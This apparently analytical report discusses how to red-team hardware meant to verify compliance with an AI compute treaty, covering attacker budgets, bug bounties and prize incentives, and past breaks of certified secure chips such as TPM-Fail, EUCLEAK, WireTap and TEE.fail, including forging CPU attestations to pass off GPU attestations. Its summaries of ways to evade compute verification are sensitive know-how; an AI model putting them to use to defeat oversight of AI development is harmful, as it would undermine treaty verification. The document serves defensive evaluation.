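The severity ratings may not suit a treaty either. Version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a widely used scale, rates a flaw "high" only if it scores at least 7.0 out of 10. A flaw that gives complete control of a device but requires physical access scores at most 6.8, unless it also affects something beyond that device. That makes sense for a company that keeps its machines behind locked doors, but under a treaty the prover has physical access to the hardware. Lucid doesn't say which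 scale it will use. The institute could easily fix this by rating each flaw according to how much forbidden computing it would hide or how much secret information it would reveal.

### Limits and results so far

Lucid says that nobody has solved the problem of scaling from two servers to 100,000 accelerators, and that the hardest parts are the number of devices in the data path and making sure that people install them correctly. A rough calculation shows why a small trial can't settle whether installation will be reliable at that scale. At eight GPUs per server, 100,000 GPUs need 12,500 servers. With a control module and a network card in each, that makes 25,000 devices. If installers make a serious mistake with one device in a thousand, a two-server trial will almost certainly contain no mistakes, while the large cluster will contain about 25. An attacker needs to find only one, although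 a single weak server might not hide enough computing to matter.

The testbed also can't verify what happens on undeclared hardware or on machines without the added equipment, so a prover with a secret data centre would not need to defeat that equipment. Lucid expects to measure and limit side channels, the indirect signals that can reveal secrets, but not to eliminate them.

Neither Lucid nor Amodo names the host institute. Amodo says the testbed is already operating, but it presents Lucid's work alongside its own as part of a shared effort, so its statement is not independent confirmation. No outside confirmation or test result appears to be public as of early October 2026. These gaps are weak evidence of a problem, since the institute may have security reasons for staying anonymous and the 18 months won't end until about the end of 2027 if they began in mid-2026. Until the institute identifies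 itself or publishes its test plan, outsiders have only Lucid's account of how independent the red team is and can't check it.

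## Budgets and prizes

Baker and colleagues ask for world-class attackers but don't say how large their budget should be. A reasonable starting point for the budget is what a state could spend on its own attack. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, sort attackers into five levels of operational capacity (OC). They designed the levels to describe thieves trying to steal an AI model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Each level includes a rough size for one operation.

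| Level | Who operates at this level | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyists, and experienced hackers attacking at random | One, with limited professional skill | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Individual professional hackers | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Criminal groups, industrial spies and terrorists; also insiders, who have less money but more access | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million |
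| OC4 | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million |
| OC5 | The most capable states, for the few operations they care about most | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion |

RAND still uses these figures in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), which applies them to the theft of research ideas. It describes OC4 operations as standard for the leading cyber powers, each of which can run more than 100 a year. An OC5 operation has a hundred times the budget of an OC4 one, so a trial that gave its attackers $50 million would have five times the budget of an ordinary state operation but only 5% of the budget of a top-priority one.

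*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, keeps the OC5 figures unchanged and sets out what an AI company would need to withstand an OC5 attacker by 2028 or 2029. It would require companies to assess a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery, to confirm that the host computer can't read protected memory, that attestations are valid and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. These are mostly checks that security features work as specified, and the requirement sets no budget for attacking the sample. Thiergart and colleagues also point out that the makers of commercial AI chips leave physical attacks out of their threat models. A chip could therefore pass the acceptance check without anyone having tested it against the attacks that a billion-dollar attacker would use.

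The OC levels fit leaks better than evasion because RAND mostly assumes a foreign state stealing in secret, which resembles a verifier trying to steal secrets through the equipment. A prover trying to evade the checks is on its own soil, and RAND warns that defence is significantly harder where intelligence services can use the power of the state at home. Such a prover might do for $10 million what would cost a foreign state far more.

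### What a state's money buys

The budgets also leave out most of what makes a state dangerous. Sharing $10 million among 100 people for a year gives each $100,000, which might cover a salary but not a semiconductor laboratory. The definition of OC4 adds "vast infrastructure" that the state has already paid for. In RAND's example, an analyst estimates that a way of running code through the Chrome browser costs $500,000 to buy or develop. The figure is an illustration, but a state that used the same method in ten operations would spend $50,000 on it per operation. A red team that has to buy its own microscopes and develop its own tools would therefore need a larger budget than the state to make the same attack.

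Judging by national budgets, a major power could probably afford $1 billion over several years. According to RAND, the US Defense Department allocated at least $3.7 billion to cyber operations in 2020 and another $2.6 billion to training. North Korea reportedly spends $400–800 million a year. In 2023 the director of the FBI implied that China had more than 175,000 hackers. An OC5 team would be less than 1% of that number, though it may be inflated, because he was speaking to the congressional committee that funds his agency.

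Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, classifies attackers by technique and doesn't give staff numbers or budgets. Commercial firms, the lowest tier, mostly attack the system's logic by modifying firmware, disguising workloads or exploiting mistakes in how a chip checks its licence. Well-resourced non-state groups can also recover keys by measuring a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions, or disturb its voltage during a check. States with specialised laboratories can open chips, probe the wiring and edit circuits with a focused ion beam. Organisers could use RAND's levels to decide how large a team to hire and Ansari's tiers to decide what equipment it needs.

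Some designs may fail against the middle tier. Ansari discusses a proposal to scatter thousands of small security blocks across a chip, each with about 40,000 transistors. He thinks this leaves little room for protection against power measurement and voltage attacks. Tools for both attacks are commercially available. A trial of this design could start with a modest team and might never need an expensive one.

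Ansari argues that tamper resistance need not be perfect, as long as cheating costs commercial and non-state attackers more than compliance and a state's attack leaves evidence that inspectors can find later. He considers it economically implausible for even a state to edit or probe thousands of chips one at a time, and worries more about a back door inserted during design or manufacture, which would spread through a whole production run.

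His argument about scale depends on the cost per chip, which nobody seems to have measured for this purpose. If each edit costs $10,000 and a forbidden training run needs 5,000 chips, the total is $50 million, which is out of reach at OC4 but only a twentieth of an OC5 budget. If each edit costs $500,000, the total is $2.5 billion and Ansari is right even about top-priority operations. A red team should therefore report the cost of its first success and the cost of repeating the attack on each additional chip. A stolen key that works on every chip would make the second figure almost zero.

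### What the field can afford

Announced research funding is small compared with any of these sums. FlexHEG research received $4.1 million in 2024, and in 2025 funders announced $2–10 million for hardware-enabled mechanisms, the broader class of controls built into or around chips. Even at the top of that range, the total is 1.4% of an OC5 budget, and it has to pay for designing equipment as well as attacking it. Companies and governments may be spending more without announcing it.

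The sums are enough to make a start on some equipment. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates that developing a demonstration tap would cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months, plus a comparatively small amount for parts. An OC3 attack, with ten professionals working for several months, would probably cost at least as much as building the device. A funder who wants an attack of that size on a new tap should therefore expect to pay at least twice the cost of the tap alone.

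A red team that wanted to experiment on fifty H100 chips would need $1.5 million at $30,000 each, more than the whole budget of an OC3 operation. The prover already owns thousands of AI chips. Unless someone lends or donates hardware, a trial with a budget of $1 million will mostly test software, taps and seals.

A red team doesn't need to match a state's budget, because it can start with the designs and source code, practise openly, and stop once it has demonstrated an attack. A state has to make the attack reliable enough to risk a treaty on. But OC5 is defined partly by expertise years ahead of public knowledge, which no commercial laboratory can sell. RAND also found that experts agreed less about what OC4 and OC5 attackers can do than about the lower levels, especially on side-channel attacks, so even organisers with $100 million would have to guess which methods to pay for.

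The possible savings justify a much larger budget than the field has now. Replacing flawed H100s would cost $60 billion, so a $10 million trial would be worth its cost if it had a 1-in-6,000 chance of preventing the replacement, and a $1 billion trial if it had a 1-in-60 chance. Those odds look favourable for equipment about to go into every large data centre, but much less so for an early prototype that its designers will change anyway. It makes sense to start with an OC3-level attack, because there is no need to test a prototype against a hundred people if ten can defeat it.

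### DARPA's bounty on secure processors

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) tried a cheaper method in 2020, when it ran its first bug bounty, a contest that paid people for reporting flaws in experimental secure processors (DARPA, 2020). The processors came from a research programme to protect systems against hardware flaws that attackers exploit through software. DARPA ran the contest, called Finding Exploits to Thwart Tampering (FETT), with the Defense Department's digital service and Synack, a company that organises outside security researchers.

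Four teams supplied designs. Lockheed Martin added a second processor that watched running programs for anomalies. MIT's Sanctum ran code in an enclave, a protected area that even the operating system couldn't read. CHERI, by SRI International and the University of Cambridge, limited which parts of memory each piece of a program could reach. The University of Michigan's Morpheus used rapidly changing encryption. Sanctum is the closest of these to the confidential computing in AI chips.

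The teams loaded the processors with programs with known weaknesses that an attacker could have exploited on an ordinary machine. DARPA also challenged contestants to write their own vulnerable programs and get past the hardware's protection. According to DARPA's *FETT Bug Bounty Helps Strengthen SSITH Hardware Defenses* (2021), more than 580 researchers spent over 13,000 hours on the contest in three months. They found ten valid flaws, seven rated critical and three high on a standard severity scale. Most of the reports came from programs contestants had written, and most of the critical flaws arose where hardware, firmware and operating system interacted.

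By the end of the contest, the teams had repaired four flaws and contestants had checked the repairs, although DARPA's contest website counts only three. The website mentions cash rewards but not the amounts. A later contest on ordinary government systems suggests the usual scale. The Defense Department paid $75,000 for reports and $35,000 in bonuses for one week of attacks (Paganini, 2022, *US DoD announced the results of the Hack US bug bounty challenge*).

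The set-up ruled out physical attacks, such as opening a chip's package, measuring its power use or firing a laser at it. Contestants worked over the internet on processors emulated on reprogrammable chips in Amazon's cloud. DARPA counts more than 980 processors tested, but these were copies of a few designs. The cloud made copies cheap, and DARPA's partner Galois had built the platform so that others could use it to test new processors. DARPA later released the platform as open source (DARPA, 2021). Designers of verification hardware could use a similar platform to test firmware and attestation code, and keep expensive laboratory time for attacks that need a real chip.

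IEEE Spectrum's *Darpa Hacks Its Secure Hardware, Fends Off Most Attacks* reports that DARPA called this a win, although the hardware hadn't resisted every attack. That view is reasonable, because the planted weaknesses would have been exploitable on unprotected processors and accounted for only a minority of the reports. The ten flaws were also useful information for a research programme that still had a phase to run. A treaty body would see the result differently, because an effort roughly the size of an OC3 operation found seven critical flaws without physical access to a chip. The 13,000 hours amount to six and a half years of full-time work, which ten people could do in about eight months.

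One contestant may have found most of the vulnerabilities. In Synack's *How I hacked my way to the top of DARPA’s hardware bug*, he describes four successful attacks on Sanctum and two on CHERI. He began by reading MIT's published source code and wondered what would happen if he set up two enclaves at once. The firmware checked the first enclave's signature but didn't stop a task from the second from running inside the first, which let him read the first enclave's decrypted contents. In another attack, he created an enclave with about a quintillion mailboxes, which made the firmware miscalculate how much memory it needed. One of his attacks on CHERI used 64 bytes that a memory function had failed to erase.

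He had useful experience, including code he had written years earlier to break into Blu-ray players, and he kept going until the final week. The other contestants averaged at most 22 hours each. A count of 580 attackers would therefore reflect a treaty body's publicity more than the rigor of its test. The number of people who worked on the problem for months would be a better measure of how hard the crowd had looked.

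The contest is also weak evidence for the security of any design that seemed to do well. DARPA's results don't show how the ten flaws were divided among the four designs, so there is no design that clearly held up and whose later history could confirm or contradict the result. The contestant describes no attack on the Lockheed Martin or Michigan processors. They may have been stronger, or he may have spent his time on the two designs whose code he could read.

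### When a prize attracts an attack

Suppose a prize is worth *V*, an attack costs *c* to attempt, and a contestant has a chance *p* of winning. A contestant who cares only about money will enter if *pV* is greater than *c*. With a $1 million prize and a 20% chance of winning, *pV* is $200,000, so the prize only tests the equipment against attacks that contestants expect to cost less than that.

At the same 20% chance of winning, a prize would have to exceed $5 million to attract an attack costing $1 million, the top of the OC3 range. It would have to exceed $50 million for the top of OC4 and $5 billion for the top of OC5. These figures are still optimistic, because a contestant who spends $150,000 on a 20% chance of winning has an 80% chance of losing all of it. A large company could treat the attempt as one of many bets, but a small laboratory might not survive the loss.

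Rivals reduce the expected winnings further. If *n* equally good contestants each have an independent chance *p* of success, and the winner is equally likely to be any of those who succeed, each can expect *V*(1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*)/*n*. For a $1 million prize and a 20% chance, this is about $134,000 with five contestants and $89,000 with ten. In practice their chances are linked, because they all fail if the device has no flaw. In the extreme case, where they all succeed or fail together, each of ten contestants can expect only $20,000. Advertising the prize more widely could therefore drive away the contestants with the most expensive methods and leave a larger number of cheap attempts. Paying for every distinct flaw instead of only the first would help, as long as contestants expect to find different ones.

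The organisers can also reduce *c*. The chips in a single eight-GPU server cost $240,000 at the price Baker and colleagues use, so no contestant in this example would buy one. DARPA avoided the problem by supplying the processors free. AI attackers could also make firmware searches cheaper, but they would save less on an attack that needs a laser and many spare chips.

Organisers could also pay some of the teams' costs in advance. If five selected teams each received a $200,000 grant and competed for the same $1 million prize, each could afford an attack costing up to about $334,000. The grants would cost $1 million, and there would be a 67% chance of also paying the prize, so the expected total would be about $1.67 million. The organisers would also know who was working on the problem.

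Money isn't the only motive. The FETT contestant writes that the difficulty attracted him, and he found it satisfying to see the designers act on his reports. People like him will attempt attacks that, by the formula, aren't worth the money, but like academics they may neglect dull attacks.

Finders may also be offered money to keep an attack secret. Suppose that a government would pay $5 million for an unreported way to cheat, while the organisers offer $1 million. A finder who cares only about money will sell to the government. Worse, the government's offer makes expensive attacks worthwhile. A 20% chance of $5 million is worth $1 million, so people with that much to spend may start looking for attacks they don't intend to report. The contest might even supply them with the designs and devices. The prize would go unclaimed, and the organisers could easily conclude that the equipment was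 strong.

Fear of prosecution lowers the value of a secret sale, and many researchers would refuse one on principle. A bigger prize would compete better with such a sale, and the organisers could vet contestants before giving them equipment. None of this would work on a contestant sent by a government.

### What it means when nobody reports a flaw

Organisers could hold a contest with a deadline, hire a team for a fixed period, or keep a bounty open for as long as the equipment is in use. The method of payment, like the choice of team, matters most when nobody reports a flaw.

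| Payment | What the organisers know about the effort | What the absence of a report shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize contest | Who entered, and their hours if the organisers record them | No entrant found an attack that was worth the cost and then chose to claim the prize | Capable teams stayed away or sold what they found |
| Paid team | Names, hours, methods and devices used | The methods this team tried didn't work | The team was unimaginative, or careless once it was sure of its fee |
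| Standing bounty | Almost nothing, apart from the reports | Nobody has yet found a flaw and preferred the reward | Nobody looked, or nobody could get hold of a device |

The earlier example, in which half of all prototypes have a serious flaw, shows the difference. Suppose a paid team has a 40% chance of finding and reporting a flaw if there is one. If the team reports nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to 38%. If there is only an even chance that an equally good team entered a contest, an unclaimed prize lowers it to 44%. A standing bounty with a 5% chance each year of drawing a valid report on a flawed prototype also lowers it to 44%, but only after five years without a report. If the yearly chance is 1%, those five years lower it only to 49%. These numbers are invented, but the organisers of a real bounty wouldn't know whether the yearly chance was 5% or 1%, so they couldn't tell how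 much the lack of reports should reassure them.

This is a good reason to spend most of a trial's budget on paid teams. Their contracts can require them to test the dull parts of the system and to record what they tried, including failures. A log of 400 attempts to lift a seal, on thirty seals, is evidence of how well the seals resist tampering, even if every attempt failed. Hours are a cruder measure of effort than attack-potential scores, which also rate skill and equipment, but much better than a head count.

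A prize can attract people whom the organisers would never have thought to hire. The contestant who broke into Sanctum was new to Synack's team, and a procurement officer might not have hired him on the basis of his work on Blu-ray players. A contest is more useful after the paid teams have finished, because the easy flaws are gone and the organisers can offer the whole prize for something new. Contests suit firmware and attestation code best, since thousands of people can attack their own copies of the software at once.

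A standing bounty is most useful after installation, because it stays open while attackers invent new methods. The equipment might be in place for ten years, and a paid trial covers only the techniques known at the time. Few outsiders would otherwise have a device to examine, so a treaty body that wants a response to its bounty will have to lend some out. It will also have to record who borrowed them and for how long, because a lack of reports is no evidence that the device is secure if nobody has borrowed one in three years.

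## Secure hardware that passed its tests and was later broken

Many secure chips already on sale went through something like a red-team trial, in which experts examined them before anyone relied on them. Attackers later broke some of these chips, often with cheap equipment. These cases show what kinds of attack earlier reviews missed, but not how likely a verification device is to fail after passing a trial.

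### What a certificate covers

Most certificates for secure hardware come from one of two schemes. One is based on FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, which are the chips and programs that encrypt data and store keys. An accredited laboratory checks that the module uses approved algorithms correctly, protects its keys and tests itself for faults. At the higher of the standard's four levels, the module must also show signs of physical tampering or respond to it. Many older products have certificates under the previous version, FIPS 140-2.

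Common Criteria is an international scheme for evaluating security products of almost any kind. The maker writes a security target, which lists the threats the product should resist, the conditions it assumes and the functions it provides. A laboratory then examines the product against it. Makers of similar products often follow a shared protection profile so that buyers can compare them. The Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL), from 1 to 7, rates how thorough the examination was and is only weak evidence of how strong the product is. A plus sign after the level means the laboratory did extra work. During the examination, the laboratory searches for vulnerabilities, and for the most demanding certificates it mounts skilled attacks and scores the effort they need.

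The assumptions behind a security evaluation matter as much as the tests. A maker can assume that its product will sit in a locked room run by trustworthy staff, and the laboratory will then not test attacks by those staff. Under a treaty, the prover owns the room and employs the staff, so the verifier cannot rely on that assumption.

### TPM-Fail

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a small security processor that keeps a computer's keys and signs statements about its software. In *TPM-FAIL* (2019), Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues examined TPMs from several makers and extracted private signing keys from two. One was an STMicroelectronics chip with a Common Criteria certificate at EAL 4+, and the other was Intel's version, which runs as firmware in its chipsets. In both, the time taken to sign leaked information about the key.

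The attacks needed no special equipment. An attacker who controlled the computer could obtain the STMicroelectronics key in 80 minutes and the Intel key in about four minutes. Researchers also recovered an Intel key over a network in about five hours. An attacker with that key could impersonate a company's VPN server.

Researchers had known about timing attacks since 1996, and the protection profile for TPMs explicitly required protection against them. *TPM-FAIL* concludes that the certification process had failed for the second time, after the discovery of weak keys in Infineon's chips. Security Boulevard's *TPM-FAIL* (2019) quotes a certified evaluator who disputed that the scheme was to blame, replying that "Common Criteria does not imply side channel analysis". That is a fair warning about the scheme in general, but a weak defence here because this profile did cover timing attacks.

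Intel traced its flaw to an outdated version of its own cryptographic library within 11 days of the report, then took nine months to release a fix. STMicroelectronics produced a new version of its chip, and the researchers confirmed four months after their report that it resisted their attacks.

For the older chips that never received the repair, STMicroelectronics recommended measures such as replacing a key after a fixed number of signatures. It warned that the surrounding system must keep anyone from bypassing these measures unnoticed. A bank could follow that advice, but a verifier couldn't because the prover runs the surrounding system.

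The company has kept seeking certificates for its TPMs. *Trusted Platform Module ST33TPHF2XSPI TPM Firmware 1.771* (Collart, 2026) is a revised security target for a later TPM and follows a newer version of the shared profile. Moghimi and colleagues had wanted a bigger change, in which the evaluation process itself would keep evolving as new attacks appear.

### EUCLEAK

In 2019 Moghimi and colleagues also noticed uneven timing in the signatures of an Infineon TPM, but found no way to exploit it. In 2024 Thomas Roche of the security firm NinjaLab extracted a signing key from another Infineon chip by measuring its electromagnetic emissions. That chip is inside the YubiKey 5, a widely used secure login device. The two findings may not have the same cause, but the failure to find an attack in 2019 would have been a poor reason to trust Infineon's signature code.

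The side-channel flaw in Infineon's cryptographic library went undetected for 14 years and through 80 of the most demanding Common Criteria evaluations, according to Candid.Technology's *Yubikey security keys found vulnerable to side-channel attacks*. If each evaluation had had an independent 5% chance of finding the flaw, the chance of all 80 missing it would have been less than 2%. Either each evaluation had a much smaller chance of finding it, or the evaluations were far from independent, perhaps because laboratories can reuse earlier results for a component they have already certified.

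Roche's attack required about €11,000 of equipment and physical possession of the device, and it would let an attacker make a working copy. This is a small risk for most people who log in with a YubiKey, but the need for physical access would hardly hinder a prover.

Yubico, which makes the YubiKey, had already moved its newer keys to different code, but owners could not update the older ones. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes how the security company NCC Group took on a request to reproduce the attack in late 2024. Organisers of a treaty trial could also ask a second team to repeat each successful attack, because others may need far more or less effort than the inventor estimated.

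### The attacks of 2025

Cloud companies and their customers relied on trusted execution environments mainly because Intel and AMD built them, and because attestation let customers check whether a machine was genuine and up to date. Certificates mattered less. Intel has two kinds of trusted execution environment for servers, SGX for individual programs and TDX for whole virtual machines. AMD's equivalent of TDX is SEV-SNP, the latest version of its SEV technology.

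In the autumn of 2025, academic teams published three physical attacks on these systems. Researchers at KU Leuven developed Battering RAM with the University of Birmingham. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap (SecurityWeek, *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*), and some of them extended it to newer hardware in TEE.fail. In each attack, someone adds a small device to the server's memory.

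| Attack | Protections defeated | Cost of equipment | Reported time | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX, AMD SEV | Under €50 | Not reported | Access to protected memory |
| WireTap | Intel SGX | Under $1,000 | 45 minutes | The machine's attestation key |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 | 3 to 15 minutes | An Intel attestation key; secret keys from programs on AMD machines |

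The WireTap time comes from SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*. For TEE.fail, Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) gives three minutes, while the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* gives about 15. The difference hardly matters for a treaty, since either would fit within a maintenance visit. TEE.fail also requires control of the server's operating system, which a prover would have.

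A stolen attestation key is worse than stolen data because an attacker can use it to make false statements about other machines. The WireTap researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that anyone with such a key could pose as genuine SGX hardware while running the code without its protection. The TEE.fail team extracted an attestation key from a machine with Intel's highest trust status, "UpToDate". According to the forum post, the team then forged a statement with nonsensical contents that passed verification with the same status.

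### What TEE.fail showed about Nvidia GPUs

On a server that uses confidential computing for AI, the CPU and the GPU each supply an attestation, and the customer needs to know that both come from the same protected machine. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues showed that once they could forge the CPU's attestation, they could pass off an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. They did not break into Nvidia's chips or steal a key from them. Both applications they tested, one of them a front end for a language model, passed the Nvidia check while running without protection.

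This suggests a simple way to cheat on a treaty. A prover could keep a few compliant servers to supply attestations and run forbidden training on the rest. A careful verifier might catch a crude version by recording the identity of every GPU and looking for repeats. Chuang and colleagues tested only these two applications, so their result doesn't show how well that defence would work across a whole data centre. An AI verification trial should include this attack, especially if the claim being verified is about which model ran.

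The low cost was also a surprise. Five years earlier, Lee, Jung and colleagues had shown in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* that someone with physical access to a server could learn secrets by observing its memory traffic. Chuang and colleagues say that work put the cost of the equipment at around $170,000. They built theirs from second-hand parts for less than $1,000, which is within the budget RAND assumes for a lone hobbyist.

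That comparison understates the cost of the hobbyist attack, because it leaves out the labour of six skilled researchers who worked out how to use the parts. But a prover needs that work done only once. Organisers who exclude an attack because it seems too expensive should therefore check when someone last tried to make it cheaper. A red team that succeeds with expensive equipment could spend a few more weeks looking for the cheapest equipment that works.

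The weakness came partly from a commercial choice. Earlier SGX processors for personal computers had stronger memory encryption but could protect only 512 megabytes. Intel weakened the encryption so that servers could protect up to a terabyte. AI could increase the pressure to make such trade-offs, since *AViD Workshop 2026* says the largest models need several terabytes for their weights alone, more than current confidential computing can practically handle.

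### The makers' replies

Intel replied to the first two attacks that it had never promised its memory encryption would fully protect against someone with physical access, and that it had said so in 2021. It did not plan to list them in the public CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities, but it recommended an extra protection on newer processors against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) again describes physical attacks of this type as out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position on SEV-SNP and says AMD plans no mitigation. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them it could not fix the memory encryption in existing processors with an update.

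These replies are reasonable for a cloud company with guards and locked cages, but they are of little use to a treaty verifier. Intel advises customers to understand how well the machines they rely on are physically protected. Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting attestations only from particular CPUs in places known to be secure. A verifier could do this for CPUs that inspectors had sealed, but it would then be relying on the seals.

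The replies also reveal a gap in Lucid Computing's European testbed. Its repair target covers only flaws with CVE entries, and an attack that works like TEE.fail might not get one. A treaty's list of failures should therefore include any attack that makes the verifier believe something false, even if the chip maker doesn't accept it as a vulnerability.

### Missed, out of scope or unknown

TPM-Fail is the clearest case of an evaluation missing a weakness, because the attack was well known and the profile covered it. EUCLEAK also looks like a miss, since the most demanding evaluations of this kind of chip normally include attacks that measure its emissions. Better testing might have caught both weaknesses.

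The three attacks of 2025 used methods that the makers had chosen not to defend against. More testing against the makers' own security claims would not have helped, because the processors could meet those claims and still be broken. A treaty body would need to write its own list of threats, starting with attacks by the owner of the building that houses the chips.

Battering RAM was also partly unforeseen. The same team had published a related attack, BadRAM, in 2024, and Intel and AMD responded with fixes. TU Graz's *Past the Perimeter* (2026), an announcement for a talk that May, says the newer attack defeats those fixes with about $50 of hardware. A trial held just after the fixes would probably have confirmed that BadRAM no longer worked but missed Battering RAM, which came about a year later.

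Even a perfect fix for one kind of leak may not stop another. Moghimi and colleagues recommended code that takes the same time whatever the key is. TEE.fail shows that keys can still be extracted from such code on an AMD processor, because the secret leaks through memory.

Software attacks have also succeeded against these technologies. A timeline by the blog Unmitigated Risk lists several. CacheWarp, in 2023, was the first software attack to let someone tamper with data that SEV-SNP protected. Two attacks on TDX followed in 2024, along with HyperTheft, which extracted the weights of AI models. In February 2025 Google disclosed a weakness in how AMD processors checked updates to their microcode, the lowest level of software in the chip.

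### Are these cases typical?

These are some of the best-known failures, so they can't show how often certified hardware fails. Researchers publish when they break something, and few people write about chips that stay secure. Calculating a failure rate would require a count of certified products, a count of those later broken, and some measure of how hard anyone had tried to break the others. Counting the failures is also difficult, because EUCLEAK could count as one failure or as 80.

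Studies that test a whole group of products avoid some of this bias, because the researchers don't know beforehand which will fail. Moghimi and colleagues examined separate TPM chips from three makers and extracted a key from one of them. The sample is tiny, but the result is much better than in the seal studies, where every design failed. The 2025 attacks are also hard to dismiss as bad luck. Chuang and colleagues say their results affect nearly all server-based trusted execution environments on the market, so a buyer could not have avoided the problem by choosing another brand.

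The standard encryption and signature methods inside these devices have withstood decades of public attack. In all of these cases, the attackers exploited how a chip used a method and did not break the mathematics. Apple's secure boot has become much harder to bypass through years of attacks and repairs. The corrected STMicroelectronics chip resisted the attack that broke the earlier version.

Even if most certified hardware is fine, the remaining risk may be acceptable for a bank but not for a treaty. A bank loses a little money for each copied card, whereas a treaty might use the same model of device in every data centre, so one undiscovered flaw could affect all of them at once. The failure rate of ordinary products would be a poor guide to that risk, even if someone had measured it.

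### Which AI verification designs are exposed

The designs for AI verification differ in how much they rely on protections like these.

| Design | What the verifier must trust in the prover's building | Exposure to the 2025 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips that sign records of their work | Keys in the chips, and usually the CPU beside them | Direct |
| Lucid's testbed | CPU and GPU protections for the model's identity; a separate module for power readings | Direct for the model's identity, less for power |
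| FlexHEG | A key in a separate processor inside a sealed enclosure | Depends on the enclosure |
| Network taps with recomputation | The taps, the cabling and a machine that the verifier supplies | Little |
| Power sensors | The sensors and their connections | Little |

*AViD Workshop 2026* similarly considers designs that rely mainly on attestations from inside an adversary's data centre unlikely to be enough against a well-resourced state, and expects outside measurements to resist some kinds of manipulation better. It also mentions two ways to reduce the trust placed in the prover's chips. One is zero-knowledge proofs, which let the verifier check mathematically that a computation was done correctly without seeing the data. These proofs have historically taken many orders of magnitude more computing than the work itself, though researchers are narrowing the gap. In the other, which Baker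 presented, the verifier challenges a machine to show what its memory holds or that it has erased that memory.

Another option is to measure how much computing AI chips do with the counters already inside them. Ansari considers this the cheapest form of metering but the weakest against an adversary, because firmware can access the counters and they were designed for debugging. He would use them only where data centre operators cooperate. Where the stakes are higher, he prefers a separate processor in an enclosure. The enclosure is easier to harden than thousands of small circuits spread across a chip, but it becomes a single point of failure.

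Moving security into a separate device doesn't solve the problem by itself. The STMicroelectronics TPM and the YubiKey were both small, separate devices that did little besides security, and attackers still got their keys. Both held a secret that was valuable to whoever physically had the device. Lucid's control module, which signs the power readings, may have the same weakness, and so would a network tap that relied only on a stored key to show that its reports could be trusted.

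Cankaya's tap design relies less on a stored secret because its fibre splitter lets the verifier check the signal directly. An attacker would have to interfere with the light or the cabling, which inspectors can at least examine.

Designers could list every secret key their system keeps in the prover's building, along with the false claims a thief could make with each one. TEE.fail shows why the list should include keys that devices share. The team attacked one computer in Secret Network, a blockchain meant to keep users' data private, and obtained the master key for the whole network. If every tap in a country used the same key, a prover could take one apart in a laboratory and forge the records of all the others without touching them.

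## What level of survival would count as ready

Cheap attacks have broken even certified chips, so a serious trial of a new verification system will probably produce at least one successful attack. The parties need to decide beforehand which successful attacks they would accept. If they wait for the results, each government will call a flaw minor or fatal depending on whether it wants the treaty.

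A readiness gate could use any of four pass rules, or a mixture of them:

| Pass rule | What it permits | What it forbids | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No successful attack | Only failed attacks | Any success, however slow, costly or harmless | A weak team or a short trial gives an easy pass |
| No attack below a stated cost | Known attacks that cost more | Cheap attacks, even ones that inspectors would notice | The cost falls after the trial |
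| A minimum chance of detecting an attack | Attacks that sometimes work | Attacks that usually go unnoticed | The attacker practises until chance hardly matters |
| No single attack that defeats every layer | The complete failure of one layer | A shared weakness that defeats all the layers at once | The attacker combines several attacks |

A rule that fails equipment after any successful attack is easy to apply, but the result depends on the attackers as much as on the equipment. All 94 seals that Johnston and Garcia studied would have failed, and so would a network tap that let the red team hide ten minutes of fine-tuning. The rule makes more sense for serious leaks, since nobody can take back a stolen model.

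Certification laboratories judge a product by how capable an attacker must be to break it. At the second-highest level of vulnerability testing under Common Criteria (2022), a product must resist attackers of "Moderate" ability, and it fails if the laboratory finds a flaw that someone with less than "High" ability could exploit. The laboratory doesn't have to look for harder attacks. If it finds one, it reports a "residual vulnerability" and the product can still pass. FMV, a Swedish certification body, requires reports only of residual vulnerabilities in the next category up, because evaluators seldom recognise the very hard ones. A treaty should require teams to report every attack they know of, however difficult or expensive, because an attack above the threshold today may soon be below it. The price of equipment for spying on a server's memory traffic fell from about $170,000 to under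 $1,000 in five years.

A detection rule accepts that some cheating will succeed, as long as the cheater runs a large enough risk of being caught. It suits evasion best, because the parties mainly want to deter cheating. The risk needed depends on what happens to a government that is caught.

The layer rule comes from the idea of overlapping defences. Baker and colleagues propose six "largely independent" layers: features inside the chips, network taps, analog sensors, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. They think each layer, fully built, could verify compliance by itself. But the taps and sensors would both send their data to trusted clusters for analysis, so one flaw in the clusters' software might defeat both. The word "single" in the rule also leaves a loophole, because a state could use one attack against the taps and another against the sensors on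 the same day. The rule should cover any combination of attacks that the team can carry out together. Organisers also can't count whistleblower programmes as having survived a laboratory trial that didn't test them.

A sensible gate would probably use a detection rule for evasion, plus a minimum attack cost to rule out attacks that almost anyone could afford. It would also use the layer rule to check the design and set a much stricter limit on leaks.

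### How laboratories score an attack

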